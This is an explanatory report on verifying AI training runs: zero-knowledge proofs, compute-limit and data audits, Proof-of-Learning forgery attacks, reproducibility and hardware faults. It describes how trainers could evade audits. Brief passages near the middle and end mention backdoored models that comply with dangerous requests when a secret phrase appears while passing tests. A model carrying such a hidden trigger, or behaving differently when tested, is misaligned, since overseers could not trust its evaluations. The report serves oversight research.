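4. ReLU leaves 1.5 unchanged, and the root of the results after ReLU has 1.5 at the same position.
5. The message that the network anchor recorded contains 1.5 at the place where the specification puts this number.

The auditor receives the roots and the verdict "pass", but none of the numbers.

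Suppose the trainer secretly used 1 instead of 1.5 as the first weight. The chips would have computed 2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the trainer commits to this true output, check 3 fails, because the declared weights give 1.5. If the trainer commits to an invented 1.5, check 5 fails, because the message contained 0.5.

The backward pass works the same way. Say machine 2 sends back a gradient of 0.5 for this output. ReLU passes it on unchanged because its input, 1.5, is positive. With a single example in the batch, the gradient for the first weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and at a learning rate of 0.25 the weight moves from 1.5 to 1.25. The new value must appear under the root of the updated weights. The next step starts from that same root, so the links lead from the initial weights to the final ones.

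The proofs cover only the numbers that the seed selects. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore distinguish what the sampled proofs establish from the claim they would like to certify, that every step followed the specification. Proving every step would close this gap but require much more computation.

### Proving that a model reaches a result

A claim about a model's results can be proved without a record of the training run. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers prove their models' benchmark scores while keeping the weights secret, so that customers don't have to take the scores on trust. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, applies the idea to language models with billions of weights and specifies an order of events that prevents the trainer from tuning the model to the test.

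The auditor first announces how to calculate the result and which values are acceptable. The trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test sequences only after that. The trainer runs the model on these sequences and proves that the committed weights give the reported value.

The usual measure is the loss on the next token. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −ln p, which is near zero when p is near 1. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04 on average. The auditor can also choose other measures. For example, the difference in loss between two sets of texts can be used to test fairness, and an unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model has memorised it.

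Choosing the acceptable range takes some care because a model can pass a test in one field after getting worse in another. In published experiments that *zkLLMPoT* cites, further training on biomedical texts lowered the loss on such texts from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised the loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63.

On one Nvidia A100, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. It would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-weight model at the reported rate per billion weights, but the trainer has to do it only once.

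The developers estimated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations, made on synthetic numbers. They did not time a complete proof for a real model. The proof also covers a whole-number copy of the weights, and the test is a single sequence of 512 tokens. If the time grew in proportion, a test with a thousand such sequences would take 36 hours for the 13-billion-weight model on one A100.

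The method is fast because it proves a single forward pass and leaves out training, so the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the training run. For the same reason, the proof does not establish how the model was made. Someone who had stolen the weights, or had trained them on forbidden data with ten times the permitted computation, could produce an equally valid proof. The developers acknowledge this and warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of the model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use. The phrase "proof of training" in the system's name is therefore misleading.

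Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) write in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing protocols prove the final model arose step by step from the training data and a random seed. They look for an alternative, which their title indicates is a proof based on how close the model is to an optimum. Such a proof would let the trainer choose how to reach that model.

A trainer can also tie a result to a particular run by proving it for the final weights in the chain of fingerprints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to do this for properties that nobody can know before the run ends, such as a benchmark score.

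### Proving that a run kept to a limit

In the same design, a trainer who wants to prove compliance with a limit includes it in the initial fingerprint and makes it public. Every step proof then carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, where F(t) must not exceed the limit

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and each step takes 2 × 10²⁰. The total reaches the limit at step 50,000, and the trainer can't make a valid proof for step 50,001. A limit on steps or tokens works the same way. For a rule about method, such as a ban on reinforcement learning, the proof includes a check of the operations in the specification.

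The program calculates the number of operations in each step from the specification, so the total is correct only if the real run matches the specification. A trainer who wants to hide computation could use a larger model, more steps or more data than declared. A wider model has weight matrices of a different shape, so the trainer cannot open their Merkle roots at the declared positions. A deeper model produces gradients that do not fit the declared last layer. Extra steps produce extra messages, which the network anchor counts.

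Hidden data calls for random checks. Let a be the amount of data the trainer used, divided by the amount declared. If the trainer spreads the hidden data evenly over the run, only 1 in a steps uses declared data. The auditor picks a step at random and asks the trainer to show that its inputs come from the committed dataset, which is called an opening. The trainer survives one opening with probability 1/a and Q openings with probability (1/a) multiplied by itself Q times. Therefore

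probability of detection = 1 − a⁻ᵠ (with Q as the exponent)

For a = 2, seven openings are enough, since 1 − 1/128 is 99.2 percent. The table shows the same calculation for smaller amounts of hidden data.

| Data used, relative to data declared (a) | Openings for 99% detection (Q) |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |
| 1.01 times | 463 |
| 1.001 times | 4,608 |

A proof that accounts for nearly all of a training run is good enough for a limit on computation, because a trainer gains little by exceeding the limit by 1 percent. It is much less reassuring for a rule about the content of the training data. In a run on ten trillion tokens, a hidden 0.1 percent is ten billion tokens, which could include a great deal of dangerous material.

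The narrower claim is also far cheaper to check. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only a compute limit would cost 15,000 to 25,000 dollars, while checking against cheating in general would take hundreds of challenges and cost 7 to 14 million dollars. The broader check may also turn out not to be feasible. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding proposal on Manifund, one of the design's creators writes that the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are robust but too expensive, or affordable but vulnerable to attack.

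### Rules about the data

To rule out even small amounts of forbidden data, the trainer has to prove something about every example. The fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues does this with a committed set of authorised examples. If a batch contains even one example from outside the set, the trainer can't produce a valid proof for that step. Skipping an update, changing the order of updates or altering the training settings also prevents a valid proof. The proof doesn't show that the examples in the set were labelled correctly, so it will still be valid if someone has labelled a pirated book as licensed.

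When nobody has drawn up such a set, the trainer can prove a statistical claim about the content. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the program runs a public classifier on a random sample from the dataset and proves that the share of flagged examples stays below a limit. The uncertainty follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With n examples in the sample and an accepted error probability δ, the true share exceeds the share in the sample by at most

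√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a sample of 10,000 examples and an error probability of 1 percent, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points. So if the classifier flags nothing in the sample, the trainer can claim that it would flag at most 1.5 percent of the dataset. An exact calculation for this case lowers the bound to 0.05 percent, which is still five billion tokens out of ten trillion if all examples are equally long. And because the classifier is public, a trainer can rewrite forbidden texts until the classifier no longer flags them.

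A regulator or copyright holder may think of a question only after the training run. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system built for this case. The trainer commits to the data, takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, and proves every training step, starting from random weights or a public pre-trained model. Later, an outsider can propose any function of the data and weights. The trainer computes the answer and proves it is correct for the same data and weights.

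They tested several such questions on small image classifiers and a film recommender:

- **Copyright.** The trainer proves that no training image resembles the copyright holder's image, as measured by features that a program extracts from both. For 1,020 photographs of flowers, this cost 108 dollars.
- **Censorship.** The trainer proves roughly where a film ranks among all films, which reveals whether the service has pushed it down. An estimate to within 5 percentage points took 600 random comparisons and cost 42 cents. An estimate to within 1 point took 14,979 and cost 10.59 dollars.
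- **Changed inputs.** The trainer trains the recommender twice, with one difference, and proves how the recommendations change. This cost 8,456 dollars.

The copyright check costs about ten cents per image, or around $100 million for a billion images at the same rate. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it relies on fixed-point arithmetic, which lowered the accuracy of the image classifiers by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The answers to an outsider's questions can also reveal secrets. ZKAudit could compute a function that outputs the training data, for example, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expect a trainer to refuse such a request. Any law that gave outsiders a right to ask questions would have to specify which refusals are legitimate.

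If the auditor can see the data and the weights, statistical tests may be enough. Choi and colleagues call any protocol for convincing an auditor of which data produced a model a "Proof-of-Training-Data". Their own protocol uses the fact that a model temporarily fits recent training data especially well. The auditor compares the model's loss on a declared text before and after the part of the run that supposedly included it. If the trainer used the text, the loss should fall more than it does on texts held back from training.

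An auditor can estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped by comparing how much the loss improves on declared texts and on texts held back from training. The auditor first sets a threshold so that the improvement falls below it on, say, 10 percent of the held-back texts. Suppose hardly any text used in training falls below the threshold. If the trainer skipped half of the declared texts, about 5 percent of the declared texts will fall below it, and dividing 5 by 10 gives the skipped fraction, one half. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. By checking 1 percent of the data, they could tell an honest run from one that had left out as little as 5 percent of a segment. They report that their new tests use 1.3 percent as much computation as training.

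The auditor cannot test the model on texts that the trainer has kept secret, so it can detect extra data only if the data moves the weights unusually far between two checkpoints. In the experiments, this happened when a segment contained 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more data of a different kind (computer code). Choi and colleagues concede that their tests miss smaller additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

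### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of execution covers only the computation that follows the initial weights, and a commitment to those weights does not show where they came from. A trainer could spend 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a model in an unmonitored data centre and commit to the result as the "initial weights" of a new run. If the new run takes 10²⁴ operations, the trainer can prove that it stayed below 10²⁵, because the running total starts at zero. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a later version of their design.

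Choi and colleagues have a remedy for models trained from scratch. The trainer hashes every example d₁ to dₙ, then hashes the results together with a freely chosen number r:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

A public random number generator turns the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document gives completely different initial weights. To pass off a trained model as a random start, the trainer would have to find a dataset and a number r that happen to generate its weights, and no search method is better than guessing. The number r has only 32 bits, which is enough for an honest trainer to repeat an experiment with different seeds.

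Making the seed depend on the whole dataset also prevents subtler attacks. Otherwise, a trainer could choose initial weights close to a desired final model, and the usual statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. A trainer who knew the weights at some step could also construct examples that push them in a chosen direction. With such a seed, the trainer must choose the data before knowing the weights.

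In a zero-knowledge design, the trainer would have to prove that the committed initial weights are exactly the ones the generator produces. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, this requires precise rules for drawing normally distributed numbers, converting them between formats and storing them. Generating the initial weights does not help with fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model. In that case, the trainer could start from a public model, as ZKAudit permits, or add a proof of the earlier run and carry its total forward.

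Computation can also enter a run through the data. Suppose a trainer has an undeclared model write the training texts. The commitment fixes these texts, every step follows the specification, and the computation total covers only the new model's training, even though the new model may pick up abilities from the undeclared one. Whether this breaks a rule depends on whether the rule counts the computation used to make the data. If it does, the trainer has to prove where the texts came from. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that when a trained model acts as the judge in reinforcement learning, the judge's training run have a separate commitment, which the main specification refers to. A trainer could declare a text-writing model in the same way. But this would not reveal an undeclared model, and trainers often don't know what wrote the text they take from the web.

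If someone has poisoned the dataset with examples designed to give the model a hidden fault, the trainer can still make a valid commitment to that data and prove that training on it was done correctly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name this as a major limitation of ZKAudit. ZKAudit's random data order does block a related attack, in which the trainer arranges harmless examples in an order that changes how the model responds to certain inputs.

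Correct training does not make a model safe, since a trainer can follow a specification perfectly and still produce a model that helps people build weapons. A result claim about the model's behaviour comes closer to establishing safety, but it covers only the tested inputs. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in the auditor's tests but comply when a request contains a secret phrase.

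### A criterion for a well-formed claim

A claim is well formed if a computer with access to all the committed data and records could decide whether it is true, without any human judgement. "The model was trained responsibly" fails this test. So does "training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations", because it does not say where the count begins or which operations belong to it. A version that passes might read:

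> The run recorded in this chain started from weights generated from the hash of its dataset and ended with the weights that have this Merkle root. Its training steps took at most 10²⁵ operations under the published counting rule, excluding those used to produce the data. If at least 1 percent of the steps had departed from the specification, the check would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing this.

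A regulator may still find this insufficient, perhaps because it omits the computation spent on synthetic data, but the wording makes the omission clear before anyone relies on the proof.

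## Can a training run be repeated bit for bit?

An auditor who repeats an honest training step can get exactly the same numbers if the chips, software and settings are all the same. By default the numbers rarely match, because the fastest software lets the order of addition vary from run to run. Fixing the order slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent in tests on eight chips. Exact repetition on another vendor's chips is still an open problem. A long run on any chips will also contain a few hardware errors that no repetition can reproduce.

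### Where the differences come from

Each operation on a graphics processor has its own program, called a kernel, which runs on a hundred or more small processors at once. Running in parallel doesn't alone make the result unpredictable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a short test that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and gets bit-for-bit identical results.

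A training run may not repeat bit for bit when several small processors add to the same number. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem in the backward pass of attention, where each processor works on one portion of the text and contributes to gradients that all of them share. The usual kernel adds each contribution as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first. Over ten runs of the same backward pass, the largest difference in the gradients averaged 0.0002 to 0.0005. With a fixed order, the difference was zero.

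Most other operations are easy to repeat exactly. The result of a matrix multiplication can vary between runs only if the kernel divides a single sum among several small processors, which is rarely necessary with the large batches used in training. Normalisation and the forward pass of attention usually compute each sum on one processor, and activation functions don't add anything up.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, have another source of variation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the company DeepSeek, explains that several chips write results into the same memory on a receiving chip, and each result's position can depend on when it arrives. When the positions change, the order of later additions also changes.

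Chips also have to add numbers they send each other. In fully sharded data parallelism, every chip stores a slice of the weights and works on its own examples, and the chips then sum their gradients. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's network switches can compute this sum in a fixed order with almost no overhead. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each matrix multiplication and must add their partial results at every layer. Inside one eight-chip machine, these sums varied from run to run once the data exceeded 128 megabytes.

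Two chip models can produce different results even when the software fixes everything it controls. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3 each add products in a different pattern fixed by the hardware, and they differ in how they round and how they treat numbers very close to zero.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

The earliest scheme for replaying neural network training simply tolerated these differences. The developers of *Proof-of-Learning* wanted to settle who owns a stolen model and to check training jobs sent out to other people's machines. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, for example every 100 steps, along with the batches and settings. After repeating an interval, the auditor accepts it if

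distance(repeated weights, saved weights) < δ

The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences between honest repetitions and much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save time, the auditor repeats only the largest updates in each epoch, since a forger would presumably have to make a large update somewhere. The developers argued that a forgery would take at least as much computation as honest training, because working backwards from the finished weights takes no less computation than working forwards.

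A forger can avoid the big jump, though, by inventing checkpoints in between. If the tolerance δ is 0.01 and the stolen model lies at a distance of 1 from some random starting weights, just over a hundred invented checkpoints can keep every step smaller than δ. The forger must still supply data and settings for which the repeated steps stay close to the invented ones, and published attacks have done this in several ways.

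Zhang and colleagues described the first such forgery. Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the scheme, replied in May 2022 with *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They conceded that a forger could exploit the tolerance, public access to the training data, and the rule for choosing which updates to check. They also admitted that the auditor cannot check whether the declared settings are sensible.

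But they doubted that the attack was realistic. Honest repetitions in the attack paper differed by only about a tenth as much as in their own experiments, and they could not get differences that low across two machines, even with deterministic operations switched on. This suggested to them that the attackers had forged and checked the record on the same machine. Saving a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100 also defeated the attack on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images.

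### Why no tolerance is provably safe

The same group soon published a more pessimistic analysis, *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that nobody can currently prove the scheme secure or insecure. They separate two things the check must establish: that the checkpoints follow from real training steps, and that the record is older than any copy of the finished model.

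For the first job, a check with a loose tolerance accepts forgeries, while a strict one rejects honest trainers. Fang and colleagues show that a best threshold exists in theory, but finding it would require a precise model of how small rounding differences change the weights over the course of training, and no such model exists.

Whether the scheme can stop someone who has stolen a model from claiming to have trained it depends on an open problem in learning theory. The thief has the final weights and needs to find a different training path that ends at them. The scheme is secure only if having those weights doesn't let the thief do this with less computation than honest training. The loss of a neural network has many separate low points, and theorists don't know whether having one of them helps in finding new paths to it.

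Fang and colleagues found two new attacks on the first job but no working attack on the second. One attack consists entirely of made-up updates that stay within the tolerance, and the other gets the auditor to check only the honest part of a record. They recommended relying more on cryptography, especially commitments.

Commitments published during the run solve the problem of age, because nobody can backdate them, but they don't change the tolerance. A trainer who may deviate by 0.01 in each interval can, in the worst case, steer the weights a distance of 10 over a thousand intervals without failing a check. It is unclear how useful that freedom would be. A tight tolerance still exposes the known ways of swapping training data, which Suliman and colleagues tested, but new attacks in this field have tended to appear quickly.

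### A repair for ownership disputes

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, tried to break this cycle by defining in advance what a forger can do. Their forger has the stolen model, the training data, the training program and even the random seed. They then make two assumptions about cost:

- No training procedure reaches the stolen model more cheaply than honest training did, unless the procedure has that model built into it.
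- Finding data that make a training step land on a chosen point costs more than running the step.

Under these assumptions, the forger must either rig the training program or present a record not based on genuine data. Chang and colleagues argue that in both cases the checkpoints contain less information about real training data than checkpoints from an honest run would.

The auditor can test this without seeing the data. The auditor uses part of the record to construct a small synthetic dataset on which the declared training program follows nearly the same path, then trains new models on the synthetic data alone and measures their accuracy on real test images. If several parties claim the model, the party whose record leads to the highest accuracy wins.

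The tests used three small image classifiers, two standard image collections, and seven forged records for each combination. With the largest synthetic datasets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record's accuracy was always higher, at 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. The margin depends heavily on the size of the synthetic dataset. On CIFAR-10, the simpler collection, at least one forgery had higher accuracy than the honest record in every completed test with 10 or 100 synthetic images.

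The method also assumes that the auditor is honest and has test data similar to the training data, and that the initial weights are genuine. For models that start from random weights, a statistical test is supposed to confirm that the weights are genuine, but Choi and colleagues pointed out that it can miss carefully chosen weights.

These assumptions may be acceptable to a court with two claimants, but they don't fit a regulator's problem, because the method ranks rival records and sets no score at which a single record counts as true. A regulated company has usually trained its model itself, and the regulator wants to know what the company left out of its record. Assuming that forgery must take less compute than training doesn't help when the company has already done the training.

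### What exact repetition costs

If an honest repetition gives identical bits, the auditor doesn't need a threshold and can compare hashes. The trainer also needs far less storage. Keeping the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. With exact repetition, the trainer can keep one checkpoint in every thousand steps, or 81 terabytes of weights plus the optimiser states, and recompute the steps in between. This works only if the trainer has also recorded the random seeds, the state of the data loader, and the exact kernels and order of addition.

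Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the training overhead on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, using fully sharded data parallelism on eight H100s:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Ordinary step | Exactly repeatable step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the backward pass of attention, which took 23 to 82 percent longer. Matrix multiplications added about 0.8 percent to the step, and communication added almost nothing. If attention's backward pass takes a tenth of the step and then takes 82 percent longer, the whole step takes 8.2 percent longer. The slowdown is larger for longer sequences because attention's work grows with the square of the sequence length, while most other work grows in proportion to it.

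The figures are a rough guide to larger runs. The ordinary step time almost doubles from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens and then rises by only 13 percent, so the amount of text per step probably varied, and the slowdown can't be extrapolated neatly to longer sequences. The test also used eight chips, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384. For a run that costs 100 million dollars, the same percentage slowdowns would add 1.6 to 8.2 million dollars, the largest item in the design's estimate of training overhead.

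### Making attention repeatable without the waiting

Much of the slowdown in attention is waiting time. In the repeatable mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, the small processors must add their contributions to each part of the gradient in numerical order. If they all start with the same part, the last one has to wait for all the others. Qiang and colleagues measured up to 37.9 percent lower throughput in this mode, so the same work takes up to 61 percent longer.

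Their remedy for the simplest case is to give each processor a different starting point. With four processors and four parts of the gradient, the schedule looks like this:

```
              time 1   time 2   time 3   time 4
processor 0   part 0   part 1   part 2   part 3
processor 1   part 1   part 2   part 3   part 0
processor 2   part 2   part 3   part 0   part 1
processor 3   part 3   part 0   part 1   part 2
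```

No two processors add to the same part at the same time, so no processor has to wait. The order of additions to each part is still fixed. For example, processors 2, 1, 0 and 3 always add to part 2 in that order.

Language models need a more complicated schedule, because each token attends only to earlier ones and some processors have less to do. The best schedules made the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times faster than the existing repeatable mode. Whole transformer blocks, the repeated units of a language model, ran about 5 percent faster on average. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say this matches the company's experience on thousands of chips. The method was slightly slower than the existing mode on sequences of 16,384 tokens when tokens could also attend to later ones, because signals between so many processors took too long.

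Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose aiming for a repeatable backward pass for attention with less than 5 percent overhead at sequence lengths of 8,192 or more. The published results fall short of this target. Even if the largest speed-up in *DASH* applied to the 61 percent slowdown measured in the same paper, attention's backward pass would still take about 26 percent longer than the ordinary version.

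The target of 5 percent overhead may be stricter than a regulator needs. For a kernel that takes a tenth of the training step, 5 percent overhead adds half a percent to training time, and the measured 8.2 percent is already within the single-digit overhead that the design allows. It would be more useful to limit the overhead of a whole training step, measured at the sequence length the developer uses. This would also cover developers who train on much longer sequences, for whom attention takes a larger share of the time.

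Some developers already accept the overhead of repeatable training for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a complete set of repeatable kernels with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no percentage. In the backward pass of attention, each small processor writes to its own memory, and a later step adds the results in a fixed order. For the experts, the software fixes the order of the tokens in advance and gives each sending chip a separate area of memory. DeepSeek wanted repeatability so it could find software bugs and faulty hardware, and trace sudden jumps in the loss.

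The coding company Cursor has similar software in production. According to Cursor's *Mixture of Kittens*, a single repeatable kernel now runs on tens of thousands of chips and handles all the computation and communication of the expert layers, which can take more than half of training time. Neither company has published a comparison with the fastest non-repeatable version of the same kernel, but they probably would not have adopted these kernels for large runs if doing so slowed training severely. For a developer that already trains this way, this part of verification would add no overhead.

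### Adding up across chips

Tensor parallelism is the main obstacle to repeatability in the measurements. Only two configurations of Nvidia's communication software gave repeatable sums for large messages inside a machine. One lost 64 percent of the bandwidth and the other 89 percent, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider unusable.

It is less clear how much this would slow a real run. They estimate in one place that the better configuration could add 6 to 10 percent to the step time, and in another that the effect is probably small because the chips can compute and communicate at the same time. They haven't tested it on a complete training step.

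The size of the messages also matters. For 2,048 tokens in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, each sum covers 67 megabytes, which is below the 128 megabytes at which the variation appeared. For 8,192 tokens, it covers 268 megabytes. A trainer might therefore avoid the problem by processing fewer tokens at a time, though this would be less efficient. The proposed long-term solution is a special kernel for eight chips that adds in a hard-coded order. It could in principle match the usual speed, since the number of chips and the size of the messages stay the same throughout the run.

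Between machines, the sums were repeatable with the default settings at every size from 32 to 1,024 megabytes. But the test used only two machines, and adding two contributions gives the same result in either order, so it is little evidence that sums would be repeatable on a cluster with thousands of machines.

### Repeating a run on different hardware

An auditor may not own a cluster like the trainer's. Using fewer chips is enough to change the results, because the matrices are divided differently and the partial sums change. *Detent* (2026), a paper on repeatable text generation, describes a method called TBIK that avoids this by adding partial results in a fixed tree order, so the output is the same however many chips share the matrix.

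Most of this work concerns text generation, where a server combines requests from many users and the answer to one request can depend on which others are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that making inference deterministic adds 34.35 percent overhead, down from 61.5 percent in the first version by Thinking Machines Lab.

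These percentages don't carry over to ordinary training, in which the trainer decides in advance what goes into each batch. They matter more for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it generated itself. The program that generates the text and the program that trains on it should agree exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates exact agreement for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

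*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from the results on text generation that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem" for large models. The experience of DeepSeek and Cursor is stronger evidence than those results that this is true of training on identical hardware. There is much less evidence that it is true of training on different chips.

*Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* is the main attempt at exact repetition. "Optimistic" means that the client accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor repeats the training and disputes it. Exact repetition makes a dispute easy to settle. If two records of a 100,000-step run agree at the start and differ at the end, the parties can compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. After 17 comparisons they find the first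 disputed step, and a judge needs to repeat only that step.

The method makes different chips agree by calculating with more precision than the final result needs and rounding after each intermediate computation. This usually removes the differences, but it fails when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. For example, if results are rounded to two decimal places and the trainer's chip computes 0.12501 while the auditor's computes 0.12499, the trainer gets 0.13 and the auditor gets 0.12. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded these borderline numbers, and the auditor follows the record. This leaves the trainer some freedom to choose the rounding direction, but only for numbers very close to a rounding boundary.

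The method gave exact agreement among three GPUs, all from Nvidia (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti), for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Those results were at 32-bit precision, so the chips had to calculate at higher precision. Large runs get much of their speed from 16-bit and even 8-bit arithmetic, and they would lose much of that speed if every intermediate step needed extra precision.

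| Difference between the original and the repetition | What makes the results agree | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | A fixed order of addition in every kernel and every exchange between chips | 1.6–8.2% slowdown on eight H100s; in use at DeepSeek and Cursor |
| Number of chips sharing a matrix | One fixed tree for all partial sums | TBIK, developed for text generation and reinforcement learning |
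| Chip model, same vendor | Extra precision and recorded rounding | Models with 23 and 117 million weights |
| Vendor | A complete description of each chip's arithmetic | None for a large model |

For the last row, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a short machine-readable description of each chip's arithmetic, from which software would generate the rules for checking that chip's computations. An auditor could then check work done on one vendor's chips without owning any. The description would have to specify the pattern of additions, the rounding and the treatment of tiny numbers, and tests on real chips would have to confirm it.

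It is unclear how many tests are enough to check a description of a chip's arithmetic. There are about 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers, so a laboratory can test every possible multiplication. But adding four products to a 32-bit running total has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try. Tests can therefore catch common mistakes in the description but can't exclude a rare combination on which the chip behaves differently. A convincing solution would also need the vendors to disclose how their circuits add, or at least to confirm the description. Until then, the practical option is to repeat steps on the same model of chip.

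### Hardware errors that look like cheating

Even perfect software can't repeat an error in the hardware. Chips occasionally return a wrong result without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at roughly one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10 million chip-hours, so it would contain

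10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100 to 10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 events.

The rate is uncertain because it comes from two 2021 papers about general-purpose processors in large data centres, and current AI chips may fail more or less often.

At these rates, a rule that every repeated step must match would condemn many honest trainers. If the errors fall in different steps of a 100,000-step run, they affect between 0.1 and 1 percent of the steps. An auditor who fully repeats 100 random steps would then find at least one mismatch in an honest run with a probability of

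1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10 percent to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Some errors vanish in rounding and do no harm, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

Checking only a few numbers per step doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a fault changed one number in a layer's output, and the chips committed to that output with a Merkle root. When the auditor later selects a different number from the same layer, the trainer repeats the step on healthy chips and gets the correct output. Its root doesn't match the published one, so the trainer can't open even the numbers the fault didn't change. Everything computed later in the step has changed too.

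Keeping few checkpoints makes the problem worse. With one checkpoint per thousand steps, a 100,000-step run has a hundred intervals. A hundred errors scattered at random would leave only about 37 percent of the intervals free of errors, and a thousand would probably leave none. The trainer would have to save the weights after every step, or detect and record each error as it happens.

Simply excusing mismatches isn't safe either, since a trainer could describe a deliberate change as a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore ask for a statistical test to distinguish faults from deliberate changes. Real faults should be random or cluster in recognisable ways, for instance around a failing row of memory or an overheated chip, while deliberate changes should have a structure that serves some purpose.

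A test of this kind has the same difficulty as the tolerance in *Proof-of-Learning*. Choosing the threshold requires a good model of the errors that occur in honest runs, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that measuring the faults of current chips has to come first. A cheater who knows the model can also produce errors that fit it.

Having to imitate hardware faults would at least restrict what a cheater can do. Training on a hidden batch changes gradients throughout the network, while a typical fault starts with one wrong result on one chip, and everything after it is computed correctly from that wrong value. An auditor could excuse only deviations that start this way, provided the trainer has kept the faulty numbers and can show where they entered the computation. That would rule out hidden batches and swapped weights, but it might not rule out a few hundred well-chosen changes to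 single numbers, whose effect on a large model is hard to predict.

Repeatable kernels would help the trainer find faults, because two working chips given the same work must return the same bits. During the run, the trainer could repeat a sample of the work on spare chips and redo any step whose results differ before publishing that step's fingerprint. Some faults would go undetected, because catching every fault this way would mean doing all the work twice.

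The success criterion for the statistical test should therefore include two error rates: the share of honest runs with realistic faults that the test wrongly rejects, and the share of dishonest runs that it accepts when the cheater knows exactly how the test works.

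## How much cheating could spot checks miss?

An auditor who fully checks 1,000 random steps of a 100,000-step run will almost certainly catch a trainer who cheated in 1 percent of the steps, but will almost certainly miss one who cheated in a single step. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a trainer can do in a few steps. Secretly exceeding a compute limit usually takes many steps, but planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase switches on, may take only about five.

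### The arithmetic of random samples

Suppose a fraction f of the items in a record is wrong and the auditor checks k of them at random. Each check lands on a correct item with probability 1 − f, so the chance of missing every wrong item is

P(miss) = (1 − f)ᵏ

The items can be numbers in a layer's output, layers in a step, or steps in a run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 numbers for each matrix multiplication. If 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, the auditor misses them all with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If 0.01 percent are wrong, the probability is 0.9999⁴⁶⁰⁵, or 63 percent. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, a layer's output for 2,048 tokens has 33.5 million numbers, so at 0.01 percent the auditor could miss more than 3,000 wrong numbers.

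The auditor can make far fewer checks when each one covers a whole step. If one step in a run of 100,000 is bad, f is 0.001 percent, and an auditor who makes 1,000 checks misses the bad step 99 percent of the time.

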